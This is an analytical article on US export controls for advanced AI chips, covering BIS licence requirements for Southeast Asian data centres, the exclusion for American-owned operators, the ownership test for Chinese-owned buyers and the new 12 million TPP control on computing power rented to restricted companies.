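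A more plausible criterion is weak prior oversight combined with a data-centre market large enough to hide an order in. If a new company in Malaysia orders 5,000 servers, the supplier can believe that they are for one of the country's many new data centres. The same order from a country with few data centres would look suspicious. This criterion explains the inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore well, and that of Thailand reasonably well. It also suggests that BIS will have to keep changing the list as data-centre construction moves to other countries.

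### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the company that finally receives or uses the chips has an American headquarters, or if its ultimate parent does. Microsoft can therefore receive H200s at its own data centre in Malaysia without applying to BIS. A Japanese or German cloud company needs a licence to receive them at a data centre in Malaysia, although it could receive the same chips in its home country without one.

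The exclusion depends on monthly reports under a new section, 743.10. Each report has to cover:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and control-list paragraph
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so the report for a delivery on Monday 30 November 2026 was due the next day. A supplier therefore has to collect the details before it ships, particularly because the exclusion applies only if the supplier meets the reporting requirements.

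Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on who must report. The key points in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assign the duty to the American recipients, but the body of the article assigns it to the exporter. Morrison Foerster says that the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports, which fits the rest of the EAR. For a server going from Taiwan to Microsoft in Malaysia, the company making the reexport would file the report, even if it had no office in the United States.

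The exclusion covers only the licence requirement for the five countries, so American operators still have to comply with the data-centre control and the Entity List. Their advantage may also be temporary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

### Two operators in one Singapore building

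Suppose two companies rent floors in the same data centre in Singapore. A Seattle cloud company owns one of the companies, and Singaporean investors own the other. In December 2026, each orders 1,000 H200s from the same Taiwanese manufacturer. Both have the same guards and power supply and are subject to the same local laws.

| Event | American-owned operator | Singaporean-owned operator |
|---|---|---|
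| Takes delivery in December | No licence; the supplier reports to BIS by 4 January 2027 | Needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Rents 400 of the chips to a Chinese company | Below the data-centre control's limit | Below the same limit, but the licence for the chips may forbid it |
| Rents all 1,000 to that company | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Sells its servers to its neighbour | Needs a licence | No licence, but the seller must report to BIS |

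The 400 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 6.3 million, roughly half the 12 million limit. BIS could use a licence condition to restrict such a rental by the Singaporean operator. It could not restrict the American operator in this way, because that company never applied for a licence.

The last row also has odd effects on sales within a single building. A Singaporean company selling used servers to an American company next door would have to tell a US government agency who owned both companies and how many chips they had exchanged. If the American company were the seller, the sale could fail because the buyer was Singaporean.

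The exclusion gives local operators a reason to look for an American owner. If the Seattle company bought its neighbour, later deliveries to the neighbour's floor would no longer need a licence under this requirement, even if the building, staff and customers stayed the same.

### Effects on the five countries

Singapore is less exposed than Nvidia's sales figures suggest. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia billed $7.7 billion to customers in Singapore, about 22% of its revenue. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

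The five-country requirement depends on where chips go, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how much trade it could affect in Singapore itself. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, and 1% of that is about $1.3 billion. This amount will be out of date because Nvidia's sales have grown quickly since.

Malaysia probably has more to lose, because many of the region's largest new data centres are there. But American companies account for much of the investment. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google announced plans to spend a total of about $17 billion on cloud services in Malaysia. These plans cover much more than AI chips, but the exclusion lets the companies bring in any covered chips they need without a licence.

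Local companies now need BIS licences to buy more covered chips, though they can rent capacity from American operators instead. Those affected include the Malaysian group YTL, which announced a $4.3 billion AI data-centre project with Nvidia in December 2023, and Singtel in Singapore, which began renting out Nvidia chips in 2024. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export licence applications were stuck at BIS. A delay may matter even if BIS eventually approves an order, since AI chips lose value as faster ones come out.

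The tighter rules on factory shipments also apply to chip designers in the five countries, who in most cases now need BIS's approval. According to the National Law Review, BIS considers a designer's location and its parent separately, so American ownership may not protect a design office in Singapore. Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Any Malaysian start-up that uses those designs for an advanced chip may now have to allow time for US vetting.

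Governments in the region had been trying to protect their access before BIS acted. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia introduced its own permits that July. Singapore brought up its continued access to advanced AI chips in its 2025 trade talks with Washington. Brazil instead offered tax relief on data-centre equipment in September 2025, which makes imports cheaper but is little help to a company that can't get a licence for them.

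Malaysia's permits did not keep it off the list, which is discouraging for other governments considering similar measures. The permits may still help Malaysian applicants, because BIS takes a country's export controls and cooperation into account when it reviews each licence application.

### Does the rule target the right places?

One argument for the rule is that it lets BIS check orders before the goods leave, which is much easier than finding them in China afterwards. In 2024, a shell company in Kuala Lumpur could order 500 Taiwanese-made servers without anyone applying to BIS, so BIS had no chance to ask why a company with no data centre wanted them.

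The requirement also covers Malaysia, the most obvious omission from the 2023 list. Malaysia would have come first on a list based specifically on the risk of AI chip smuggling.

As critics can point out, smugglers will move to countries the rule does not cover. A company that can register in Kuala Lumpur can also register in Manila, and BIS can only add the Philippines after noticing the problem. But smugglers need a believable customer with enough space and electricity for the servers, and small markets have fewer of these. Some chips will still get past the rule, though this does not mean it will fail.

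The stronger objection is that most buyers in the five countries are lawful, and the rule burdens them because of what others have done. BIS can answer that a licence requirement is not a ban, but this would be more convincing if it presumed approval for ordinary buyers, as it does in Saudi Arabia. Without that presumption, a lawful operator can't promise its customers that their chips will arrive.

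The licence requirement burdens local suppliers of computing power more than users of it. A Malaysian hospital can rent chips in Amazon's Malaysian data centres without anyone applying for a licence to serve it, but a Malaysian cloud company that wants the hospital's business has to wait for permission to buy the same chips. Users also lose if less competition raises prices, or if they need a local provider, perhaps because they don't want a foreign company to hold sensitive records.

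BIS has a good reason to treat American companies differently, because it is easier to act against them if they break the rules. US prosecutors can demand records from an American parent and bring its executives to court, which is much harder with a company whose owners and staff are all in Singapore. American companies also benefit commercially from this preference, but that doesn't make the enforcement reason a pretext.

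Yet an American headquarters is weak evidence that a company is honest. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that were exported or nearly exported in breach of the rules. BIS can also punish foreign operators severely. If it added a Singaporean data centre to the Entity List, the data centre would lose its supply of American chips and parts, and probably much of its business.

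The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could keep the licence requirement but make it easier for trustworthy local operators to receive chips. In the UAE, it vets particular recipients and lets them receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS justified this partly by the UAE's commitments to prevent diversion and to invest in American data centres. A similar list of approved recipients for Singapore could include a local operator that kept good records and allowed inspections.

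The November rule abolished validated end user status for data centres. BIS had good reasons to drop the Diffusion Rule's national caps, but those reasons didn't require it to drop advance vetting too. A careful Singaporean company can now obtain licences one at a time, while an American company there needs only a supplier that files its reports on time.

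## Buyers outside China with a Chinese parent company

Since November 2026, almost any buyer in Singapore or Malaysia without an American parent has needed a BIS licence to receive covered chips. Chinese-owned buyers there had already needed one for three years, under a separate control based on the buyer's ownership.

Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, in force since 17 November 2023, requires a licence to supply covered chips and servers "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is. The National Law Review (2026) counts 22 countries in D:5, so the rule also covers Russian-owned and Iranian-owned buyers, but nearly all the debate has been about Chinese-owned ones.

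A Thai subsidiary of a company run from Hangzhou meets this test through its parent, even if a Singapore holding company sits between them. A company run from Shanghai meets it through its own headquarters, even if its parent is German, so chips for its Bangkok branch need a licence. The wording sets no ownership threshold, so some cases are hard to decide.

### How the requirement became uncertain

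The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved part of this control, the requirement for ".a" items such as the H200, from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide licence requirement (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). On paper this changed little for Chinese-owned buyers, since the worldwide requirement covers them too.

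In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The ownership requirement for the H200 was in a provision that this announcement appeared to cover, so some companies concluded that they could sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence.

There were good reasons to doubt that conclusion. BIS had suspended the rule's new requirements, but the ownership requirement dated from 2023. If the move to section 742.6 had suspended it, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for a less powerful ".b" chip but not for an H200. When BIS relaxed its policy on H200 exports to China in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, which it would have had no reason to do if those sales didn't need a licence.

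The legal position became even less clear on 12 May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress and to the office's head. The practical effect was probably small, because the office could not make BIS enforce anything.

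### How many chips Chinese-owned companies bought

It is hard to say how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in Southeast Asia during this period. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, but import figures record where servers arrive, not who owns the buyer. American cloud companies were also expanding in the region, and many Chinese companies rented chips instead of buying them.

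Press reports give only a rough sense of scale. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on AI computing outside China, though ByteDance disputed this. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would pay for about 136,000 chips. ByteDance may have bought far fewer, since such a budget would also have to cover rent, buildings and networking.

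The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. At the same assumed price, that is about 40,000 chips. The newspaper said US officials were investigating Megaspeed's ties to China, while Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed's purchases can't simply be counted as those of a Chinese subsidiary, because its ties to China were under investigation.

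### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that covered chips for a restricted company need a licence even if the company receives them in a third country such as Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS said its policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's destination-based requirements did not apply to chips for such a company.

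The guidance also gave some relief to data centres that already had the chips. Until further notice, "bona fide" operators acting consistently with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them. The EAR prohibit anyone who knows that an item was exported in breach of the rules from dealing with it in certain ways, including using or servicing it. Without the relief, an operator that learned from the guidance that its H200s had needed a licence might have had to switch them off.

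Companies that had sold without a licence to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China could say that BIS had closed a gap and was calling it a clarification. Their complaint about how BIS handled the matter was fair, because BIS had told companies not to worry about a section of the regulations and then waited a year to say which part of it still applied.

Even so, "clarification" is the better description, because the ownership requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS had never announced an end to it. The confusion is a reason for lower penalties on companies that made an honest mistake, but it doesn't show that their sales needed no licence.

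### What "for an entity" covers

The May guidance dealt with Chinese-owned companies that receive chips. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, BIS went further and said that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to such companies as consignees or end users. On this reading, the words "for an entity" also cover shipments on a restricted company's behalf. Holland & Knight quote two examples from BIS:

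- The restricted company is the purchaser, directly or indirectly.
- The restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the total computing power.

Suppose Tencent buys 500 H200s and has them delivered to an independent data centre in Japan, which will run them for Tencent. The Japanese company is the consignee, but Tencent is the purchaser, so the shipment needs a licence under the first example. The shipment would also need a licence, under the second example, if the Japanese company bought the chips itself to rent more than half of its computing power to Tencent.

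The more-than-half test is separate from the new control on data centres, which has a limit of 12 million TPP. The first measures a share of the data centre's computing power and the second an amount. For an independent data centre in Japan with a single Chinese customer, they can give different results:

| H200s in the data centre | H200s the Chinese customer uses | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
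|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No (6.3 million) |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes (19.0 million) |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes (63.3 million) |

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the answer in either column is "yes", unless an exclusion or exception applies. The older control can therefore affect a small data centre well below the new limit.

The test is less clear when a data centre has several customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each use a quarter of a data centre, they use 75% of it between them, but none is the primary user. BIS's example refers to "an entity of concern" in the singular, which suggests that their shares should not be added together. The new control refers to "companies" and counts their combined share.

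The share of a data centre's computing power rented to a Chinese company can also change, for example from 40% when the servers arrive to 60% a year later. BIS's brief explanation does not make clear whether the later increase affects the original delivery, or whether "total compute" means installed capacity or capacity in use.

### Did those words always cover rented chips?

BIS has a good argument that, in a purchase, the word "for" covers the company the delivery is meant to serve, even if someone else receives it. In ordinary English, a server sent to a warehouse in Malaysia can be "for" a company in Shenzhen. If the control applied only to recipients, a Chinese company could avoid it by having an independent warehouse sign for its chips.

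The same reasoning applies to some rentals. If a supplier knows that a Chinese customer has already agreed to use every chip in an order, the order would naturally be described as being for that customer. Indosat bought chips in Indonesia for a Shanghai company to use remotely. The purchase seemed lawful at the time, but on BIS's reading it may have needed a licence.

BIS also presents the November rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, which implies that some alignment already existed.

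But the notice that created the 2023 control makes it hard to believe that the control always covered rentals. In that notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on Chinese companies' use of rented computing power and said it was still considering how to regulate that use. If a data centre rented mainly to a Chinese company had already needed a licence for its chips, BIS would probably have said so there.

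Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had also issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and that it reaffirmed this in 2014. It concludes that, before November 2026, the controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in places that could not receive the chips. BIS can reply that the opinion was about renting out computing power, while its reading is about the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre. The distinction is sound, but a supplier reading the opinion would have had little reason to make it.

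In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that chips for cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers might need a licence if the supplier knew the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help develop weapons of mass destruction. That condition would be unnecessary for a data centre used mainly by a Chinese company if the chips already needed a licence. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute.

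The 50% limit also looks more like a new rule than an explanation of an old one. "For" may mean "mainly for", and more than half is a reasonable definition of "mainly", but a company reading the 2023 text could not have known that 49% of a data centre's computing power was acceptable and 51% was not.

Outside lawyers have mostly been sceptical. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past data-centre projects "significant but contestable". The National Law Review describes BIS's position as retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly treat renting out computing power as supplying chips "for an entity" in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the November rule addressed a "gap", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the existing control already covered the main cases.

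The 2023 wording therefore supports one part of BIS's reading better than the other. It covers indirect purchases well enough, and probably orders placed specifically for one Chinese customer, but it does not clearly cover a general cloud company that happened to rent 60% of its capacity to a Chinese company. Suppliers have known BIS's position on such cases only since November 2026, so that position is a much better guide to new shipments than to old ones.

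An American court might make a similar distinction. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation meets several other conditions. One is that the interpretation must not cause "unfair surprise", for example by penalising conduct the agency had long left alone. A supplier that relied on the 2009 opinion could argue this, but it would be harder for one that had helped a Chinese buyer hide behind a local company.

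### The call for self-disclosure

BIS advised companies that had breached the control, as BIS interprets it, to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. The May guidance had already mentioned this procedure, which is in section 764.5 of the EAR.

A company that sold H200s directly to a Chinese subsidiary in 2025 has the clearest reason to consider disclosing the sale, because its best defence is that it misunderstood the non-enforcement policy. The choice is harder for a company that supplied an independent data centre with mainly Chinese customers. Disclosure would alert BIS to a sale the company may believe was lawful, but staying silent could look worse if BIS later found out. The company can report the facts without accepting BIS's interpretation, but it would still have to trace who used the chips and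 how much of the data centre they used.

Many suppliers will not have that information. Before November 2026 they had less reason to ask a data centre how its computing power was divided among its customers, and the data centre may not have kept the figures.

### Which buyers count as Chinese-owned

A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia is clearly a restricted company, even if all its staff and customers are Malaysian, because Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Tencent's registration in the Cayman Islands does not change this, and neither does its largest shareholder, a Dutch investment company with a little under a quarter of the shares. Since 19 November 2026, shipments to the subsidiary have needed a licence because of their destination as well.

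The chance of getting that licence depends on the chip. BIS presumes it will deny most applications involving restricted companies. A&O Shearman says BIS currently reviews applications case by case for some less powerful chips going to China or Macau, or to "entities headquartered in such jurisdictions". This could help a Chinese company that buys H200s for a site abroad, but it is less clear that it helps a separately incorporated subsidiary headquartered in Malaysia.

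A company that moves its headquarters from China to Singapore, as the start-up behind the AI agent Manus did in 2025, is a harder case. If the company has really moved and has no parent in China, the wording of the 2023 control no longer covers it. Its history and its founders' nationality are not part of the test.

It can be hard to decide whether a company has really moved its headquarters. American courts face a similar question when they decide which state a company belongs to in order to determine whether a federal court can hear a case. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the place where senior managers direct and coordinate the business, and said that an office used only for board meetings would not be enough. BIS does not have to use that definition, but it would be a sensible one. A company with a registered office in Singapore and its chief executive, finance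 staff and engineers in Beijing would probably still have its headquarters in Beijing.

The National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the November rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". In the rule, BIS tells suppliers to find out whether a data centre checks its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau.

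A minority Chinese stake does not normally make a company Chinese-owned. If a Shanghai fund holds 30% of a Singapore data-centre company and a Singaporean family holds the rest, the fund is not its parent in the usual sense. The fund might count as the parent if it could appoint most of the directors or veto the budget. Holland & Knight think the November rule's instructions on checking customers use "ultimate parent" in a broad sense that includes control as well as ownership.

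Those instructions seem to add more to the questions a supplier has to ask than to the group of companies that need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security still describes the new data-centre control as applying to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Jones Day describes it more broadly, as covering companies that people or businesses in those countries own or control. A 30% stake is a reason to ask about voting rights and board seats under the Bureau's description, and under Jones Day's it could lead to a licence requirement if the answers show control.

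Having Chinese managers does not by itself make a Singapore company restricted. Suppose three Chinese citizens who live in Singapore own and run a data-centre company there. The company has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, and nationality is not one of the control's criteria. BIS has not written a rule that requires a supplier to refuse the sale merely because of the owners' passports.

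It is less certain whether the controls apply if an individual owns the whole company and runs it from Shenzhen. An individual is not a "parent company", so the ultimate-parent test does not obviously apply. But BIS could say that the company's real headquarters are in Shenzhen, where its owner makes the decisions. The supplier would also have to consider whether the owner was buying the chips for a Chinese company.

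### The separate rule on affiliates of listed companies

The ownership test for chips is easy to confuse with the "50 per cent rule", or affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025. That rule extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other US government lists to any company in which they owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners.

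| | Ownership test for chips | Affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership matters | A parent headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country | Companies on the Entity List or certain other lists, in any country |
| How much ownership | No percentage; it depends on who the ultimate parent is | 50% or more, adding listed owners together |
| What needs a licence | Covered chips and servers, with related items | Whatever needs a licence for the listed owner |

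Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence for H200s because of the ownership test. Tencent is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the affiliates rule does not use that list. The affiliates rule would cover far more goods for a Singapore company half-owned by Huawei, which is on the Entity List. That company could need a licence even for ordinary American goods such as office chairs.

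The two rules also treat minority owners differently. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a Singapore company, the affiliates rule covers it because their stakes add up to 55%. The other rule may not, because neither owner is clearly its ultimate parent. If listed companies' stakes total less than 50%, the affiliates rule treats them as a red flag that the supplier has to look into.

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025, after the United States and China agreed to a trade truce. The suspension runs through 9 November 2026, and the rule applies again after that unless the bureau extends the suspension. A supplier therefore has to check for an extension before it treats an unlisted affiliate as unrestricted.

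Whether the affiliates rule applies matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is a Chinese company on the Entity List already needs a licence under the ownership test. The rule would make more difference to subsidiaries of Entity List companies in other countries. If one of the Malaysian companies that BIS added to the list in November 2026 owned 60% of a company in Japan, an H200 for the Japanese company would need a licence under the affiliates rule but not under the ownership test.

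## Computing power rented from data centres abroad

A company in Shenzhen that can't get H200s can still rent time on them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its code and data over the internet, and the data centre runs the job and sends back the results. BIS had no express control on such rentals until 19 November 2026, when section 744.24 of the EAR took effect. The section requires a licence for covered chips in foreign data centres that supply restricted companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

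### Why renting computing power was not an export

BIS's original position was that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. It set this out in January 2009 in an advisory opinion, a letter in which it applies the rules to facts that a company has described. The EAR apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. BIS reasoned that the provider supplies a service instead, because the customer runs programs on machines that stay where they are and receives no goods, software or technology from the provider.

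Under the opinion, a program that the provider sent the customer for connecting to the machines could still need a licence, like any other export. The customer's own results could need one too, for instance if an engineer designed a missile part on rented machines and downloaded the drawings in another country. BIS regarded the customer as the exporter of such drawings, because the customer got the main benefit from sending them.

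BIS built on the 2009 opinion twice. In 2011 it told a provider that having foreign employees maintain servers with customers' controlled data did not by itself require licences, because the customers were the exporters of that data. In 2014 it applied the 2009 reasoning to software that customers use over the internet without downloading it.

This is a fair reading of regulations written about items, but it has an odd result for AI chips. A developer wants an H200 for the calculations it can do, so a Shenzhen company that rents 1,000 of them gets most of the benefit of owning them.

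The opinions still let BIS control the trade through the supply of chips. Delivering chips to a data centre is an export or reexport of goods, whatever the data centre does with them. BIS can therefore make delivery depend on who will use the computing power, as it does in section 744.24, without treating the rental itself as an export.

### Earlier attempts to deal with cloud services

The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until 18 December on its October 2023 chip rule and on possible further controls. One topic was "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power. The agency asked whether providers could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model with dangerous uses. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but often cannot see what the customer is running on them.

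In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule based on the President's emergency powers rather than on ECRA. American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have cut off particular customers or countries, but ordinary rentals would not have needed a licence.

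The Biden administration took comments until the end of April 2024 and left office without finishing the rule. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that called for the reports on model training, but his own January 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, stayed in place. Even if finished, the rule would not have covered much of the trade, because it did not apply to a Malaysian company renting out its own H200s.

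The AI Diffusion Rule addressed rented computing power by restricting exports of the weights of advanced closed-weight models. If a Chinese company trained such a model on rented chips in Malaysia, sending the weights to China could have required a licence. BIS stopped enforcing that restriction in May 2025 along with the rest of the rule.

On the day BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it issued the policy statement on training models for Chinese customers, which applied if the supplier knew of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. BIS warned that a data centre could be making an in-country transfer if it started such training on chips it already had. It also warned that Americans who helped with the training could need a licence, even if they supplied only a service.

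The statement probably stopped few rentals, since a customer working for Chinese military intelligence is unlikely to tell its cloud provider. But it introduced the idea that a "transfer" of chips can happen without the chips leaving their racks, and BIS used that idea again in November 2026 without the military condition.

### What section 744.24 requires

A supplier needs a licence under the new section if all of these are true:

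- It is exporting, reexporting or transferring covered chips or servers, or related software or technology.
- The items are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.
- The data centre is providing, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for restricted companies.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

BIS reviews applications case by case. No License Exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise, the National Law Review notes.

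The rule uses "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that it changed the term following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but in this rule an "SI semiconductor" is what earlier rules called an AI chip, such as the H200.

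The section covers 4A090, the ".z" entries, and everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe the new definition of aggregate TPP as the sum for the covered chips in a group. A chip below the 3A090 thresholds therefore seems to add nothing to the total. A data centre could rent a Chinese company 10,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, and still be outside the section. BIS could respond with an "is informed" letter, as it did for Nvidia's own sales of the H20.

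The condition about restricted companies applies to the data centre, not to the chips in the shipment. Suppose an operator in Japan already rents 1,000 H200s to Chinese companies and orders one more server for a German customer. The new server is going to a data centre that "is providing" more than the limit, so as the condition is worded, a supplier that knows this needs a licence to ship it. An operator that passes the limit without authorisation therefore puts its whole supply of covered chips at risk.

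The rule's text supports both of the lawyers' readings of what happens if a data centre won't give enough information about its customers. As quoted in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", but the supplier can still resolve the red flag before shipping.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

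BIS did not convert the limit into numbers of chips, but the National Law Review has estimated them for common hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

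Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 TPP by the H200's 15,832 TPP gives 757.96, so a data centre can rent at most 757 H200s to restricted companies.

At eight chips to a server, 758 H200s fill 95 servers. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they need roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. The National Law Review notes for comparison that BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A supplier that still uses 10 megawatts to decide which customers to question would miss data centres well above the new limit.

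A Chinese developer could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 abroad without taking a data centre over the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. On 757 chips, the same job would take about five months instead of two, assuming it ran as efficiently. Newer models, however, often need much more computation.

TPP measures processing speed, so the limit does not depend on how long the rental lasts. The wording that law firms quote sets no minimum period. A data centre that rents 758 H200s to a Chinese company for an afternoon exceeds the limit, while one that rents out 757 for three years stays below it despite supplying far more computation. A limit on total chip-hours would track a customer's training capacity better, but nobody could check it when the chips were delivered.

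### When the two tests disagree

The 12 million limit and BIS's more-than-half reading of the older ownership control can lead to opposite results for the same rental. If the Singapore company in the example order rents 700 of its 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to one Chinese company, the rented chips have an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, which is below the limit, but they make up 70% of the data centre's computing power.

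The results are reversed for a larger data centre. If the operator has 5,000 H200s and rents out 1,000, the rented chips provide 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit but only 20% of the data centre's total.

About 758 H200s add up to 12 million TPP. In a data centre that contains only H200s, a growing Chinese customer therefore reaches that limit before it reaches half of the data centre only if the data centre has more than about 1,516 chips. With B200s, the figure is about 667 chips. Most commercial AI data centres are probably large enough for the 12 million limit to matter more.

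The test that applies also determines how BIS reviews an application. BIS presumes that it will deny most applications under the ownership control, but it reviews those under section 744.24 case by case. Under these policies, a Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 B200s in Japan has a better chance of getting them from a data centre with 10,000 than from one with 1,200, although it would get the same 36 million TPP from either.

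This makes some sense because an operator with many other customers depends less on the Chinese customer and has more to lose by breaking the rules. But a developer can train the same model in either data centre, and BIS's stated worry is what Chinese companies do with the computing power.

### Whose use counts towards the limit

Three unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 300 H200s in the same data centre. Each would use 4.7 million TPP, and together they would use 14.2 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not make clear whether separate customers' use is added together. The regulation refers to "companies", which suggests that it is, and an operator that ignored the total would be taking a considerable risk. But BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately.

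BIS could defend either answer. Counting customers' chips together stops one developer from splitting an order between several companies that appear unconnected. But forty small Chinese businesses with 20 chips each could not train one large model between them unless they cooperated, yet their combined 800 chips would exceed the limit. An operator in Singapore with many small Chinese customers needs to know which answer is right.

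The same difference in wording affects universities. A state university in Beijing is an entity but not a company in the ordinary sense, so a narrow reading would exclude its rentals. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, given its concern about weapons research. Many of the universities that worry it most are already on the Entity List.

An operator also has to count "linked" data centres together, meaning sites connected by physical or digital networks that let them work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H200s in Singapore and 400 across the border in Johor, each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the control applies.

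Large cloud companies routinely link their sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. Separation might keep two sites from counting as linked for this purpose, but the Chinese customer would lose the backup that cloud customers normally expect.

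The control limits what each data centre supplies, so a Chinese company can obtain more in total by renting from several. It could rent 500 H200s from one operator in Japan and 500 from an unconnected operator in South Korea. It would then have 15.8 million TPP, but each operator would have supplied only 7.9 million. Slow connections between the sites would be a serious handicap for a single large training run. They matter much less for answering users' questions with a finished model, because each site can run its own copy.

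The outcome is less clear if the customer uses its own software to make the two sites share work. The definition describes how the facilities operate and does not obviously require one operator to own both or to have linked them. But an operator that doesn't know about the other site can hardly have "knowledge" of the combined total.

### When a data centre changes its customers

The control still applies after the chips arrive, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. Whoever holds the chips therefore needs a licence before the data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.

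Suppose the Malaysian data centre rents all 1,000 of its H200s to a German carmaker until March 2027. If it then rents 700 to a Chinese developer, it stays below the limit. If the developer asks for 58 more in June, the operator needs a licence before it agrees, even though nobody has shipped or sold anything since the servers arrived.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. A monthly review would probably not be enough, because cloud customers can often add machines within minutes without speaking to anyone. An operator without a licence would therefore be wise to enforce the cap in its software.

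Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about later changes of use and tell it to follow the EAR's "know your customer" guidance. Servers that arrived before 19 November 2026 came without this notice, but according to the National Law Review, chips already installed can also need authorisation.

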